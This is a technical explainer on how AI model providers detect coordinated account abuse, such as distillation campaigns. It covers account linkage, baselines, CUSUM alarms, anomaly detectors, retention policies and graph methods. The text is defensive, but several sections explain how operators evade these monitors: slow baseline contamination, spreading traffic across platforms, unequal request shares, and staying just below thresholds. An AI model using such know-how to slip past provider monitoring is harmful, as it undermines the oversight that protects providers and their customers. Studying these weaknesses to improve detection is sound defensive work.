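The scored pairs form a graph. In *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026), each record is a node, and each candidate pair is an edge weighted by the pair's score. A provider can also make each shared attribute, such as a card or device, a node and connect it to the accounts that used it. This is more compact, because a card that paid for 1,000 accounts needs only 1,000 edges, while connecting every pair of those accounts would take 499,500.

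Finally, the provider divides the graph into entities. With hard links, it treats two accounts as one entity whenever they pass a fixed test. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* works this way on prison, probation and court records, where any pair above a probability threshold counts as one person and receives a common identifier. The simplest way to form larger groups is to put all accounts connected by a chain of links into one entity. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a device with C, then A and C end up in the same entity even if they have nothing in common. The Fellegi–Sunter method does not prevent this because, as *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) points out, it assumes that each pair matches independently of all the others. A single false link can therefore merge two large groups. More cautious clustering methods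 require several links between two groups before merging them.

When a link is probabilistic, the provider keeps the probability and uses it in later calculations. If an account that sent 1,000 requests has a 30% chance of belonging to a group, it adds 300 requests to the group's expected total. This estimate is good enough for deciding where to investigate, but the provider needs stronger evidence about each account before banning it, because a mistaken ban hurts someone.

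### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a service has a million accounts, and one operator controls 1,000 of them. Those accounts form about 500,000 of the 500 billion possible pairs, so the prior odds that two random accounts share an operator are one in a million. The provider compares three signals.

| Signal (illustrative) | Same-operator pairs that share it | Other pairs that share it | Likelihood ratio |
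|---|---|---|---|
| Payment instrument | 50% | 0.0005% | 100,000 |
| Network and hour of use | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Prompt template | 60% | 0.3% | 200 |

If two accounts share all three, the posterior odds are 1/1,000,000 × 100,000 × 50 × 200, or 1,000 to 1 in favour of a common operator. Without the payment match, the odds are 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. The payment match alone is not enough either, because its ratio of 100,000 raises the prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000 to only 1 to 10.

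About 150,000 pairs of the operator's accounts share both the network signal and the template, but so do 15 million pairs of unrelated accounts. Also requiring a payment match leaves 75,000 of the operator's pairs and only 75 of the unrelated ones.

These figures assume that the signals are independent. Suppose many of the unrelated matches come from university courses, where a lecturer hands out a prompt template and the students use it in the same hour on the campus network. The course then causes both the network match and the template match. Among unrelated pairs that share the network and hour, perhaps 15% also share the template, instead of 0.3%. If the figure for the operator's own pairs is still 60%, the template match contributes a likelihood ratio of only 4 after the provider has counted the network match.

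| Evidence (illustrative) | Odds if the signals are independent | Odds if they share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Network, hour and template | 1 to 100 | 1 to 5,000 |
| The same, plus payment | 1,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

Multiplying all three ratios would overstate the odds by a factor of 50. Among pairs that share all three signals, the provider would expect about one wrong link in 1,000 but get about one in 21. The provider can avoid this by treating network, hour and template as one combined signal and measuring how often unrelated pairs share the whole combination. In this example, 30% of the operator's pairs and 0.15% of other pairs share it, so the combined ratio is 200 rather than the 10,000 that multiplying gives.

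Blocking can also lead the provider to count evidence twice. The prior of one in a million applies to random pairs of accounts. If the provider raises this prior because all its candidate pairs come from blocks of accounts that share a card, it has already used the payment match and must not also multiply by 100,000 for it.

### Unrelated people merged, one operator split

Shared networks cause most of the obvious false merges. A university may route thousands of students through a few addresses, and a virtual private network (VPN), which relays its customers' traffic through its own servers, does the same for people with no connection to each other. If 20,000 accounts use one VPN address, they form about 200 million pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. A hard link on network address would merge these accounts into one customer, whose total usage would look like an attack. The merge would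 also dilute the signal from a real attacker on that VPN.

The provider can reduce this problem by giving each value its own weight, since sharing an address with two other accounts is much stronger evidence than sharing one with 20,000. The Fellegi–Sunter method allows this because a comparison can record which value two records agree on as well as that they agree. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* gives the example of two people whose initials agree "and are J&M".

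The opposite error is to treat one operator's accounts as belonging to many customers. The operator can give each account its own card, address and email, and the likelihood ratios help little when accounts have no such details in common. If operators learn that shared cards expose them, the proportion of same-operator pairs that share a card might fall from 50% to 1%. Those pairs would still be easy to link, but linking the other 99% would require different evidence. The provider can look for accounts that behave alike, but no method can link accounts that have no observable connection.

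Some operators are split into separate entities because different companies hold the evidence linking their accounts. According to AI News, the proxy networks that Anthropic identified spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and third-party cloud platforms. Okta, an identity management company, describes a 2026 reseller called Poison Claude that offered discounted access to Anthropic's models. Okta thinks the access probably came through fraudulent sign-ups to Amazon's cloud, which at the time gave new customers up to $200 in credits. Buyers paid in cryptocurrency, and each received an API key. In such a case, Amazon would have the sign-up records and the reseller would know who the buyers were, but Anthropic might have neither kind of information.

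A stricter threshold produces fewer false merges and more splits, and a looser one does the reverse. A provider can reasonably use a loose threshold to choose which groups to examine and a strict one before acting against an account.

### Many end users behind one API key

Linking accounts does not help when one account carries requests from thousands of people. A business that builds an application on a model usually sends all its users' requests under its own key, so a provider that sees a single harmful request cannot tell whether one user or the whole business is at fault. The same problem arises inside companies. Lu and colleagues quote an engineer at the logistics firm Flexport who finds it "almost impossible" to tell who is using a service through shared API keys. Cloudflare addresses this by having employees log in at a gateway, which adds a verified user ID to each request's records.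 But those records belong to the customer, and the model provider does not automatically receive them.

Providers ask developers to supply identifiers for their users. OpenAI's scrambled safety identifier replaced an older parameter called "user", according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. For people who use a product without logging in, OpenAI accepts a session ID, which distinguishes visitors during a session but doesn't link the same visitor's sessions from one day to the next.

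OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier once it has blocked it, and the block works only if the developer also stops the person from opening a new account. OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests to many providers, sends a provider a hashed identity if the provider requires one. If a customer has not supplied an identifier, all its requests share a single identity, so a block that one end user triggers can affect the entire account.

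With Anthropic's *User Profiles*, a platform can register each end customer, including any company it resells access to, and identify that customer in the header of each request. A profile can include the customer's country, account status and hashed email address. Anthropic does not verify these details, but a platform can send its customers a link to a verification portal.

Hashed identifiers have limits even when the developer is honest. Two applications may hash different things, such as an email address in one and an internal customer number in the other, so the same person appears under two unrelated codes. Hashing also does not make people anonymous. Anyone who has a list of email addresses and knows the hashing method can hash every address and look for matches, unless the developer added a secret value before hashing. The secret value protects users, but if each developer picks a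 different one, the provider cannot link the same person across applications.

### The price in privacy

Linking accounts works best when a provider keeps detailed records for a long time, which many business customers refuse to accept. A linked record is also more sensitive than the separate records it combines, since it connects a person's payments, locations and questions.

OpenAI keeps API abuse monitoring logs, including prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same limit for API inputs and outputs, but its newer *API and data retention* states that the company keeps no prompts or answers by default except for its most capable models. Under a zero data retention contract, the provider does not store prompts or answers after processing a request, though both companies make exceptions.

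| Arrangement | Prompts and answers | If a system flags them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default API terms | OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days | It may keep them longer to prevent harm |
| OpenAI, zero retention | OpenAI keeps none, except images that may show child sexual abuse | Staff cannot read them, except for those images |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer stores them | OpenAI sees the type and severity of the alert |
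| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep what its classifiers flag | Staff may read them |
| Anthropic, zero retention | Anthropic keeps none | It may keep them for up to two years |
| Anthropic, most capable models | Anthropic or the cloud platform keeps them for 30 days | Approved reviewers may read them |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer can store them | The customer reviews them |

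Zero data retention mainly removes content. OpenAI's terms treat account, billing and usage records separately, so a provider can still compare payment cards and request timing, but it loses the prompts it would need to recognise a decomposition attack. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks for zero-retention customers assess each interaction individually.

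Anthropic first dealt with this by refusing zero retention for its strongest models, the Mythos class. From June 2026, it required customers of these models to accept 30 days of storage on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule on the grounds that some attacks, such as repeated probing of the safeguards, become visible only across many requests. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access. Anthropic had expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to its risk report, as quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

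The data retention requirement was unpopular. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them because storing the data would violate privacy rules, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The legal objection probably overstates what the law forbids. Under the GDPR, companies may process personal data to prevent fraud, but they must collect no more than they need and delete it once it is no longer needed for that purpose. A 30-day security log can meet those conditions. Still, network addresses and hashed emails usually count as personal data, and every additional company that holds customer records requires new contracts, notices and audits.

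Both providers have since moved towards leaving the data with the customer. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing in August 2026. Its automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, while the data stays in storage the customer controls or is encrypted with keys only the customer holds. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published the following month, describes a similar system that scans a rolling window of traffic and sends its flags directly to the customer. Anthropic planned to release it in phases that autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1, the widely available versions of these models, with zero retention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer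 now has to staff the alert queue.

These designs suit a bank whose keys someone has stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief and can read its own logs. They are less suited to a campaign spread over many customers, because each customer sees only its own part and neither company has explained how far its system can compare content across customers. Alerting the customer achieves nothing if the customer is the attacker, so the value of these designs depends heavily on who qualifies for them. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

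Even without such contracts, a 30-day limit restricts what a provider can link. Some distillation campaigns lasted for months, and if an attacker waits five weeks between two halves of a task, the provider may have already deleted its record of the first half. Keeping hashes or embeddings for longer would help, but both are derived from the customer's content, and an embedding preserves much of that content's meaning. A provider that has promised to delete prompts would have to explain why it kept hashes or embeddings of them.

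## Setting baselines and scoring departures from them

Once a provider has logged its traffic and linked the accounts it can, it needs a baseline for ordinary use. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) starts with several daily measurements of each account, which the provider can compare with the account's own past and with its peers. The same procedure works for a payment card or a group of linkable accounts, but single accounts make simpler examples.

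### Choosing features

A useful feature is fairly stable for honest customers and hard for an attacker to keep normal while still getting the work done.

| Feature | How to measure it | What might shift it in a campaign | What else might shift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratio | Output tokens divided by input tokens | Short prompts that ask for long worked answers | A customer starts generating reports |
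| Session rhythm | Hours of use, and variation in the gaps between requests | A script that runs all night | A new scheduled job |
| Topic spread | Average distance between the embeddings of an account's prompts | A narrow focus on one capability, or a reseller's mixture of buyers | A new project |
| Refusal rate | Share of requests that the model or a filter refuses | Probing of the filters | A security firm's legitimate research |
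| Model choice | Share of requests that go to each model | A sudden move to the strongest model | A price cut |

Rates are unreliable for small accounts, since one refusal in two requests is a rate of 50%. The provider can correct for this by adding imaginary typical requests to every account. If the normal refusal rate is 1% and the provider adds 100 requests, the small account's rate becomes (1 + 1) / (2 + 100), or about 2%. It also helps to take logarithms of volumes, so that a doubling counts the same for small and large customers.

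### Comparing an account with its past and its peers

A z-score is the distance of a value from its expected level, in SDs. The usual version takes the mean and SD of past values, and one extreme day can distort both. A robust z-score uses medians instead:

*z* = (*x* − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here *x* is today's value, and MAD (median absolute deviation) is the median distance of the past values from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the SD when the values follow a normal distribution.

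Suppose an account sent 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110 and 900 requests on the last seven days, and 200 today. The mean is 214 and the SD is 302, so the ordinary z-score is about −0.05 and today looks unremarkable. The median is 100 and the MAD is 5, so the robust z-score is 13.5. The robust z-score divides by the MAD, which is zero for an agent that sends exactly eight requests every day, so the provider has to set a minimum value for the denominator.

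For the peer comparison, the provider uses the same formula but replaces the account's past values with today's values from other accounts, which should have a similar kind of use. According to *TraceLab* (2026), coding agents differ from chat in their long accumulated context, their frequent calls triggered by tools and the human-paced gaps between requests. On the production platform that *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) describes, agents rather than users triggered 35.8% of tasks, and those tasks were lighter on average. A peer group that mixes agent and chat traffic has such a wide spread that few accounts stand out.

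The provider should form peer groups from traits other than the ones it is scoring. If it clusters accounts by token ratio and then scores their token ratios, the accounts in a campaign may end up as one another's peers, and each will look normal.

A provider can look for stolen keys by comparing an account's activity with its own past, and for accounts that an attacker opened for a campaign by comparing them with their peers. An honest customer with an unusual business also differs from its peers every day, so the provider probably needs to give a persistent peer difference less weight once a reviewer has explained it.

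Cloudflare's product for monitoring a company's own AI use applies such a rule. It raises an alert if a session costs more than twice the 95th percentile of that user's sessions over the last 30 days and also exceeds the 99th percentile for the whole organisation, which was $200 in Cloudflare's internal traffic. The second condition prevents alerts about trivial sums. Lu and colleagues motivate the design with an agent that always spends $5 and suddenly runs a $50 session, but with a $200 floor, neither that session nor a campaign of many cheap sessions would raise an alert.

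The 95th percentile also adapts quickly. If an account moves to a higher level and stays there, sessions at that level make up 5% of a 30-day window after about a day and a half, and the percentile rises to that level. A median would take 15 days.

### A risk score that decays

An analyst needs one number per account. A simple way to get one is to add up the day's departures and let old ones fade:

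*R*ₜ = λ × *R*ₜ₋₁ + Σ *wⱼ* × max(0, |*zⱼ*,ₜ| − 2)

*R*ₜ is the risk score on day *t*, and *zⱼ*,ₜ is the z-score of feature *j* on that day. The weight *wⱼ* reflects how much the provider trusts the feature, and departures smaller than 2 SD add nothing to the score. The decay factor λ is between 0 and 1. Without decay, every long-standing customer would eventually accumulate a high score. With a half-life of seven days, λ is about 0.906, so a score of 80 falls to 40 after a week in which nothing is added.

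The features in the sum should be reasonably distinct. Session cost and output tokens, for example, measure almost the same thing, so giving both full weight counts one departure twice.

A decaying score detects sudden changes well but can miss small persistent ones. If an account adds 5 points every day and the half-life is seven days, its score levels off at about 53, however long the campaign lasts. A provider that reviews accounts at 60 would never review this one. A daily departure below 2 SD adds nothing to the score.

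### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) keeps small departures instead of discarding them. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it for detecting a lasting change in a stream of measurements:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

Each day the provider adds the account's z-score to a running sum and subtracts a small allowance *k*. An honest account has an average *z* of zero, so the allowance pulls its sum back towards zero. If the average rises above *k*, the sum tends to grow, and the provider raises an alarm when it reaches a level *h*. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) explains that Page's chart has a barrier at zero, which the sum can't fall below. Without the barrier, quiet months could push an account's sum far below zero and delay the alarm if its scores later rose.

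In an example with illustrative figures throughout, *k* = 0.25, *h* = 5, and an attacker's account scores 0.5 SD too high every day. Its sum grows by an average of 0.25 a day, so it needs about 20 days to reach 5. If the provider has linked 100 such accounts, the earlier formula for a group gives their pooled daily score a shift of 100 × 0.5 / √100, or 5 SD. The pooled sum grows by an average of 4.75 a day and raises an alarm on the first day about 40% of the time, and almost always by the second.

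The 20-day figure is slightly pessimistic, because chance variation often carries the sum over the line early. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses an approximation by David Siegmund for the average time to an alarm:

average time ≈ (e^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²), where Δ = shift − *k* and *b* = *h* + 1.166

For the attacker's single account, this gives an average of about 17 days before an alarm. For an honest account, with a shift of zero, it gives 142 days. At that rate, a service with a million honest accounts would get about 7,000 false alarms a day. To reduce that to one a day, the provider would have to raise *h* to about 22.3, and the attacker's account would then run for 86 days on average before an alarm.

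| What the provider scores (illustrative) | Alarm level | False alarms per day | Days to detect the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 single accounts | 5 | 7,000 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 single accounts | 22.3 | 1 | 86 |
| 10,000 groups of 100 accounts | 5 | 70 | 1 or 2 |
| 10,000 groups of 100 accounts | 13.1 | 1 | About 3 |

Pooling cuts the delay from 86 days to three only if all 100 of the campaign's accounts are in one group. The times also depend on the change lasting. If the attacker abandons an account after two weeks, its own sum will usually not have reached even the lower level.

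These calculations assume that scores are normally distributed and independent between accounts and between days. Honest customers' scores don't meet these assumptions exactly. If the scores within each group have a correlation of only 0.05, the pooled score has an SD of 2.4 instead of 1, and an honest group raises a false alarm about every two weeks instead of every 142 days. Scores are also correlated between days, for example when a deadline keeps a customer busy all week. If each day's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, false alarms become several times as frequent. The provider can reduce both problems by comparing Mondays with Mondays, subtracting changes that all accounts share, and setting *h* from past traffic instead of from the formula.

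An attacker who stays closer to normal takes longer to detect. At a fixed false alarm rate, and with *k* set to half the shift, halving the shift roughly quadruples the time to detection. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* makes the same argument for tests of prompt content, where a small but lasting difference from honest traffic delays detection without preventing it. Eventual detection is guaranteed only if the baseline does not change in the meantime.

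### Simple statistics and learned detectors

A z-score measures one feature at a time, so it can miss unusual combinations. For example, an account might generate long outputs at night when its peers often do one or the other but rarely both. Learned detectors can pick up such combinations. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a random feature, and scores a point as unusual if only a few splits isolate it. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. In the usual design for insider threats, according to *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026), the network compresses 26 features of one user's day into 16 numbers, and the reconstruction error is the score. A sequence model uses the order of events, so it can in principle detect ordinary actions in an unusual order.

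Evidence is mixed on whether this extra complexity improves results. *ICLAD* (2026) cites several comparisons on tabular data in which deep models did not consistently outperform strong classical methods. Most insider-threat research uses a family of data sets called CERT. One version has 2,000 normal users and 99 malicious ones, all synthetic. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) attributes CERT's popularity to the difficulty of obtaining real labelled data.

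*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) compares how well detectors identify the malicious users in the CERT data set, using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed users and false accusations and has a maximum of 1. A baseline of rules and thresholds scored 0.491. Of two learned methods, an isolation forest scored 0.609 and a one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around normal data) scored 0.450. The framework's own method, which correlates several kinds of evidence, beat all three. CERT is not real enterprise data, although the paper describes it that way, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on real staff.

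The choice of final detector may also matter less than the data it receives. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) feeds the reconstruction errors of a sequence model and an autoencoder into three anomaly detectors and reports that they can give identical results because the errors already separate the unusual cases.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) compares a complex intrusion detector, Kitsune, with a simple packet count. Kitsune computes 115 features per packet and feeds them to 12 autoencoders, with another autoencoder on top. The test data are a two-hour recording of a small network in which the Mirai malware starts to spread. For the baseline, the researchers counted packets in ten-second windows and flagged counts outside the normal range. At a false positive rate of 0.1% of packets, Kitsune detected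 88.2% of the malicious packets and the count detected 99.6%. The researchers don't claim that counting packets would work on real networks. The infection in this recording was so obvious that even a simple method could catch it, and the more complex model might well do better against a quiet campaign. Their objection is that an experiment without a simple baseline can't show whether the added complexity helps.

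### Evidence from model traffic

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the full procedure, with per-account baselines, peer groups and risk scores, on a model provider's own logs with known attacks. The same is true of isolation forests, autoencoders and sequence models. Cloudflare published its thresholds but no detection rates. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a provider's claim that its classifiers often ban distillation accounts within two hours, with a false positive rate below 0.1% (presumably of accounts). The methods behind that claim are not public.

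The closest substitutes test the content of prompts. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) compare a batch of 1,500 queries with past honest queries by measuring how much the two sets of embeddings differ. They built the batches from 14 pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones. The test flagged 0.3% of honest batches, 93.7% of those in which a tenth of the queries came from an attacker, and 59% of those in which a twentieth did. DATE, a learned text anomaly detector, flagged 12.5% of honest batches and only 56.7% of those with a tenth from an attacker. In a sensitivity test on five of the pairings, detection at the one-twentieth share fell from 74.4% to 1.2% when the batch shrank from 1,500 queries to 100. This matters because few single accounts send 1,500 queries in a short time.

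These error rates look much worse on real traffic over time. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* ran the same kind of test on weeks of real chat logs with simulated campaigns added. The test was set to raise false alarms in 1% of attack-free weeks but raised them in 11.6%, and it caught a campaign of mathematics questions in 60% of weeks. Liu and colleagues drew their honest test batches from the same pool as their reference, so their data contained no drift. On the chat logs, per-account tests caught at most 1% of campaigns. The best group-level test caught 93% of the mathematics campaigns with false alarms in 0.7% of weeks, but the campaign's accounts made up at least 14% of those monitored, far more than any provider should expect.

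Researchers can now at least study how honest use varies. Nixon, Durbin and Standhartinger (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, released a one-year production trace that includes individual users' behaviour. Khilar's timing tests on three hours of traffic from the hosting company Chutes show why such data matter. Simulated and light traffic almost never reached the alarm threshold of 6 standard deviations by chance, but heavy production traffic needed a different threshold.

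### How baselines fail

A new account has no history to compare with, so the provider can start from the peer median and shift gradually to the account's own median. For example, the baseline after *n* days could be (*n* × own median + 10 × peer median) / (*n* + 10), which gives the account's own history a weight of one third after five days. If the provider handles this period badly, every account will have a cluster of extreme scores in its first week, and analysts will soon learn to ignore them.

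Comparing an account with its peers works less well if many of them belong to the campaign. In the earlier example of 5,000 customers of one card issuer, 2,000 were campaign accounts with scores 0.5 SD too high. They raise the group's median by about 0.2 SD, so each campaign account appears only 0.3 SD above its peers. With *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 5, the average time to an alarm grows from 17 days to about 31.

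A product launch raises the median z-score across all accounts on a single day, and the provider can subtract that jump. But campaigns also respond to launches. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during the campaign it attributes to the Chinese company MiniMax, the operation redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A provider that ignores every change in model choice during launch week would discard this evidence. It could look at how fast and how completely accounts switch, but there are no published figures for how quickly ordinary customers switch.

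Agents change an account's normal volume. When a developer who used to type questions starts running a coding agent, the account's traffic may rise tenfold in a day, much as it would after a key theft. The account's daily totals then form two peaks, one for days with the agent and one for days without it, and the median may describe neither kind of day. This pattern is a sign that the provider should keep separate baselines for the two kinds of traffic. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* reports that a minority of sessions, those that run several requests in parallel, account for most requests. One session can therefore double an account's daily total.

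Slow contamination is the most serious failure, because the campaign becomes part of the baseline. Suppose an account's level rises by 0.016 SD a day and the provider compares it with the mean of the previous 30 days. The account stays about 0.25 SD above that mean, which is roughly the allowance *k*, so its cumulative sum has no upward trend. After a year the account is nearly 6 SD above where it began.

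Liu and colleagues measured contamination by adding attack queries to the reference data and recalibrating the test.

| Attack queries in the reference | Honest batches flagged | Batches with 5% attack queries flagged | Batches with 10% attack queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

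At 1% contamination, the detection rate for the most diluted attacks fell by half while the false alarm rate stayed the same, so a provider that monitors only false alarms would miss the problem. At 5% and above, the failure is obvious because honest traffic differs from the reference and triggers false alarms. Batches with the same mixture as the reference look normal.

Contamination can also distort the threshold. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from past weeks, so contaminated data determine it once they make up more than 1% of the history. When a simulated campaign grew slowly through the calibration period, the most robust detector's weekly detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and another's fell from 80% to 2%.

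The study advises providers to keep frozen copies of old baselines beside the rolling ones, and Liu and colleagues recommend a trusted reference set with controlled updates. A frozen baseline would expose the slow climb described above, but it becomes outdated. On the same chat logs, thresholds fixed once on early weeks raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%. A start-up whose product is gaining users will also rise steadily above its frozen baseline. The two baselines are therefore most useful together, and a growing gap between them is a reason to look at the account.

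### Unusual is not the same as malicious

Even a perfect baseline measures only how unusual an account is. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made this a central objection to learned intrusion detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). *Mind the Gap* (2020) summarises the six difficulties they identified. Machine learning is better at finding things that resemble known examples than things that differ from them. Errors have serious consequences, normal behaviour varies enormously, sound evaluation is hard, and the attacker adapts. The sixth difficulty is a "semantic gap" between what a detector outputs and what an operator needs to know. For example, a provider may learn that an account's token ratio is 6 SD above normal without learning whether the customer is copying the model or writing a long report.

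A partial answer is to restrict detection to behaviour whose meaning is clear. Paxson did this three years later in the detector of distributed password guessing, since a coordinated rise in failed logins has few innocent explanations. Output tokens are a less clear signal because a customer's usage can rise for dozens of innocent reasons.

Another response is to use anomalies only to decide what a person should review. Lu and colleagues take this position, since their product neither judges intent nor blocks anyone. This adds little work if the list is short and reviewers have enough context. They argue that a jump in spending on coding may be fine for an engineer, but not the same jump in a category the account has never used. A provider can also start with a few accounts already confirmed as hostile through other evidence and search for similar ones, a task machine learning does well.

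The objection about evaluation has held up best. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, a follow-up ten years later, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half had, at least in part, the problem of being evaluated only in the laboratory.

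## Finding accounts that act together

Baselines score one account at a time, or a group the provider has already formed using something like a shared payment card. If a careful operator gives every account its own card and address and keeps each account's behaviour ordinary, the provider can still compare accounts with one another and look for behaviour too similar to be independent. The provider doesn't need to know who the operator is or find anything harmful in the requests. *EVILCOHORT* (2015), which tried this kind of detection on a webmail service and four social networks, reports finding accounts controlled by botnets (networks of hijacked computers) even when those accounts posted nothing malicious.

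### What a common operator leaves behind

An operator usually runs many accounts with one program that works through one list of tasks, so the accounts tend to start, pause and stop together. But busy accounts also overlap by chance. If two unrelated accounts are each active in a random fraction *q* of hours, both are active in *q*² of the hours and at least one is active in 2*q* − *q*². They therefore share *q* / (2 − *q*) of their active hours, which is 2.6% when *q* is 5% but 82% when *q* is 90%. Two agents that run day and night will look synchronised even if different people own them, so rare events are more informative, such as both stopping for the same 40 minutes while the service was working.

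The accounts may also share a prompt template. The provider can replace names, numbers and pasted text with placeholders before hashing, so that the template has the same hash even when those details change. Finding reworded versions still requires embeddings.

Similar request counts across accounts suggest that a program is distributing the work. If it assigns each request to a random account and the average account gets 670, the counts will have a standard deviation of about √670, or 26. Nearly all the accounts will have between 590 and 750 requests. Unrelated customers normally differ far more, since some send ten requests and others ten thousand. An operator can easily hide this pattern by giving the accounts unequal shares.

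The provider can also check whether accounts in a group start using a new model at the same time. Suppose 10% of ordinary accounts try the model on its first day. Among 100 unrelated accounts, the provider would expect about ten to try it that day, give or take three, so a group in which 50 do is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Replacement accounts are perhaps the strongest sign of coordination, because the provider chooses when to ban the old ones. Suppose 100 accounts together send 10,000 requests a day from one template, and the provider bans 50 of them. If the total soon returns to 10,000, the accounts whose traffic rose are good candidates for the same campaign. They may resume the list where the banned accounts stopped, much as the 138 addresses in the password-guessing case worked through one alphabetical list of usernames.

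### Matching actions in time

Social networks had to deal with coordinated accounts years before language model services did, because attackers sell fake likes and followers in bulk. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook ran on its own data and Instagram's. They suggest that attackers' accounts act together partly because machines and network addresses cost money and buyers want a certain number of likes by a deadline. A company that distils a rival's model may be under similar pressure if it needs the data before its next release.

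SynchroTrap works in six steps:

1. It reduces each action to an account, a time and a "constraint object", which is something the attacker cannot easily vary. For logins this is the network address, and for likes it is the page that receives them.
2. It counts two actions by different accounts as a match if they have the same constraint object and fall within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
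3. It measures the similarity of two accounts as the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions. If one account acts ten times, another acts 12 times and eight of these actions match, the similarity is 8 / (10 + 12 − 8), or 0.57.
4. It links two accounts if their similarity over a period such as a week is high enough, either on one constraint object or across all of them.
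5. It puts all accounts connected by a chain of links into one cluster.
6. It discards small clusters. Facebook's security team set the cutoff at 200 accounts, because almost all the accounts in larger clusters turned out to be malicious.

The system compares only accounts that share a constraint object, because comparing every pair of Facebook's users would have been impossible. It runs these comparisons in daily batches and adds up the results each week. Some network addresses still had more than 100,000 users a day, so the researchers had to split the traffic from those addresses into short overlapping periods to finish in time.

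In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts were malicious in each of the five kinds of activity SynchroTrap covered. Facebook's existing defences for page likes, Instagram follows and logins had missed between 76% and 98% of the accounts that SynchroTrap found in those activities.

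These results from a real service are impressive, but they don't show how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed. The cutoff of 200 also reflects how people use a social network, where strangers rarely repeat the same actions at the same times for a week. Customers of a model provider often run identical software, so a cluster of 200 accounts would be much weaker evidence of an attack.

An attacker can also spread actions over more time or more addresses. Cao and colleagues argue that SynchroTrap limits even an attacker with unlimited accounts, because only a limited number of schedules avoid overlapping too much. They show that if the period contains *w* matching windows, the number of active accounts per constraint object cannot exceed the number of ways to choose half of those windows. With hourly windows over a week, *w* is 168 and the limit is more than 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to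 give practical protection. Spreading the actions out still takes the attacker time and money, however.

### Finding dense blocks

An attacker who keeps accounts from acting at the same time may still have to use the same objects from many of them. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) detects this overlap without using timing. It starts from a graph that connects users to the things they act on, such as reviewers to products. A model provider could connect accounts to prompt templates. A campaign would then appear as a dense block, a set of accounts that nearly all connect to the same templates.

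FRAUDAR measures the density of a set *S* of accounts and objects as

*g*(*S*) = (sum of the weights of the links inside *S*) / (number of accounts and objects in *S*)

Each link has a weight of 1 / log(*d* + 5), where *d* is the number of accounts connected to that object, so links to popular objects count for less. The algorithm starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the account or object whose removal leaves the highest density. When nothing is left, it returns the densest set it found along the way. Hooi and colleagues prove that this set is at least half as dense as the densest one in the graph. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of links.

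The following figures are illustrative and assume that nobody outside each group uses its templates.

| Group | Accounts | Templates | Links | Density without weights | Density with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign in which each account uses 40 of 50 templates | 100 | 50 | 4,000 | 26.7 | 6.0 |
| Readers of a popular tutorial | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Class with a fixed list of exercises | 300 | 20 | 6,000 | 18.8 | 3.3 |
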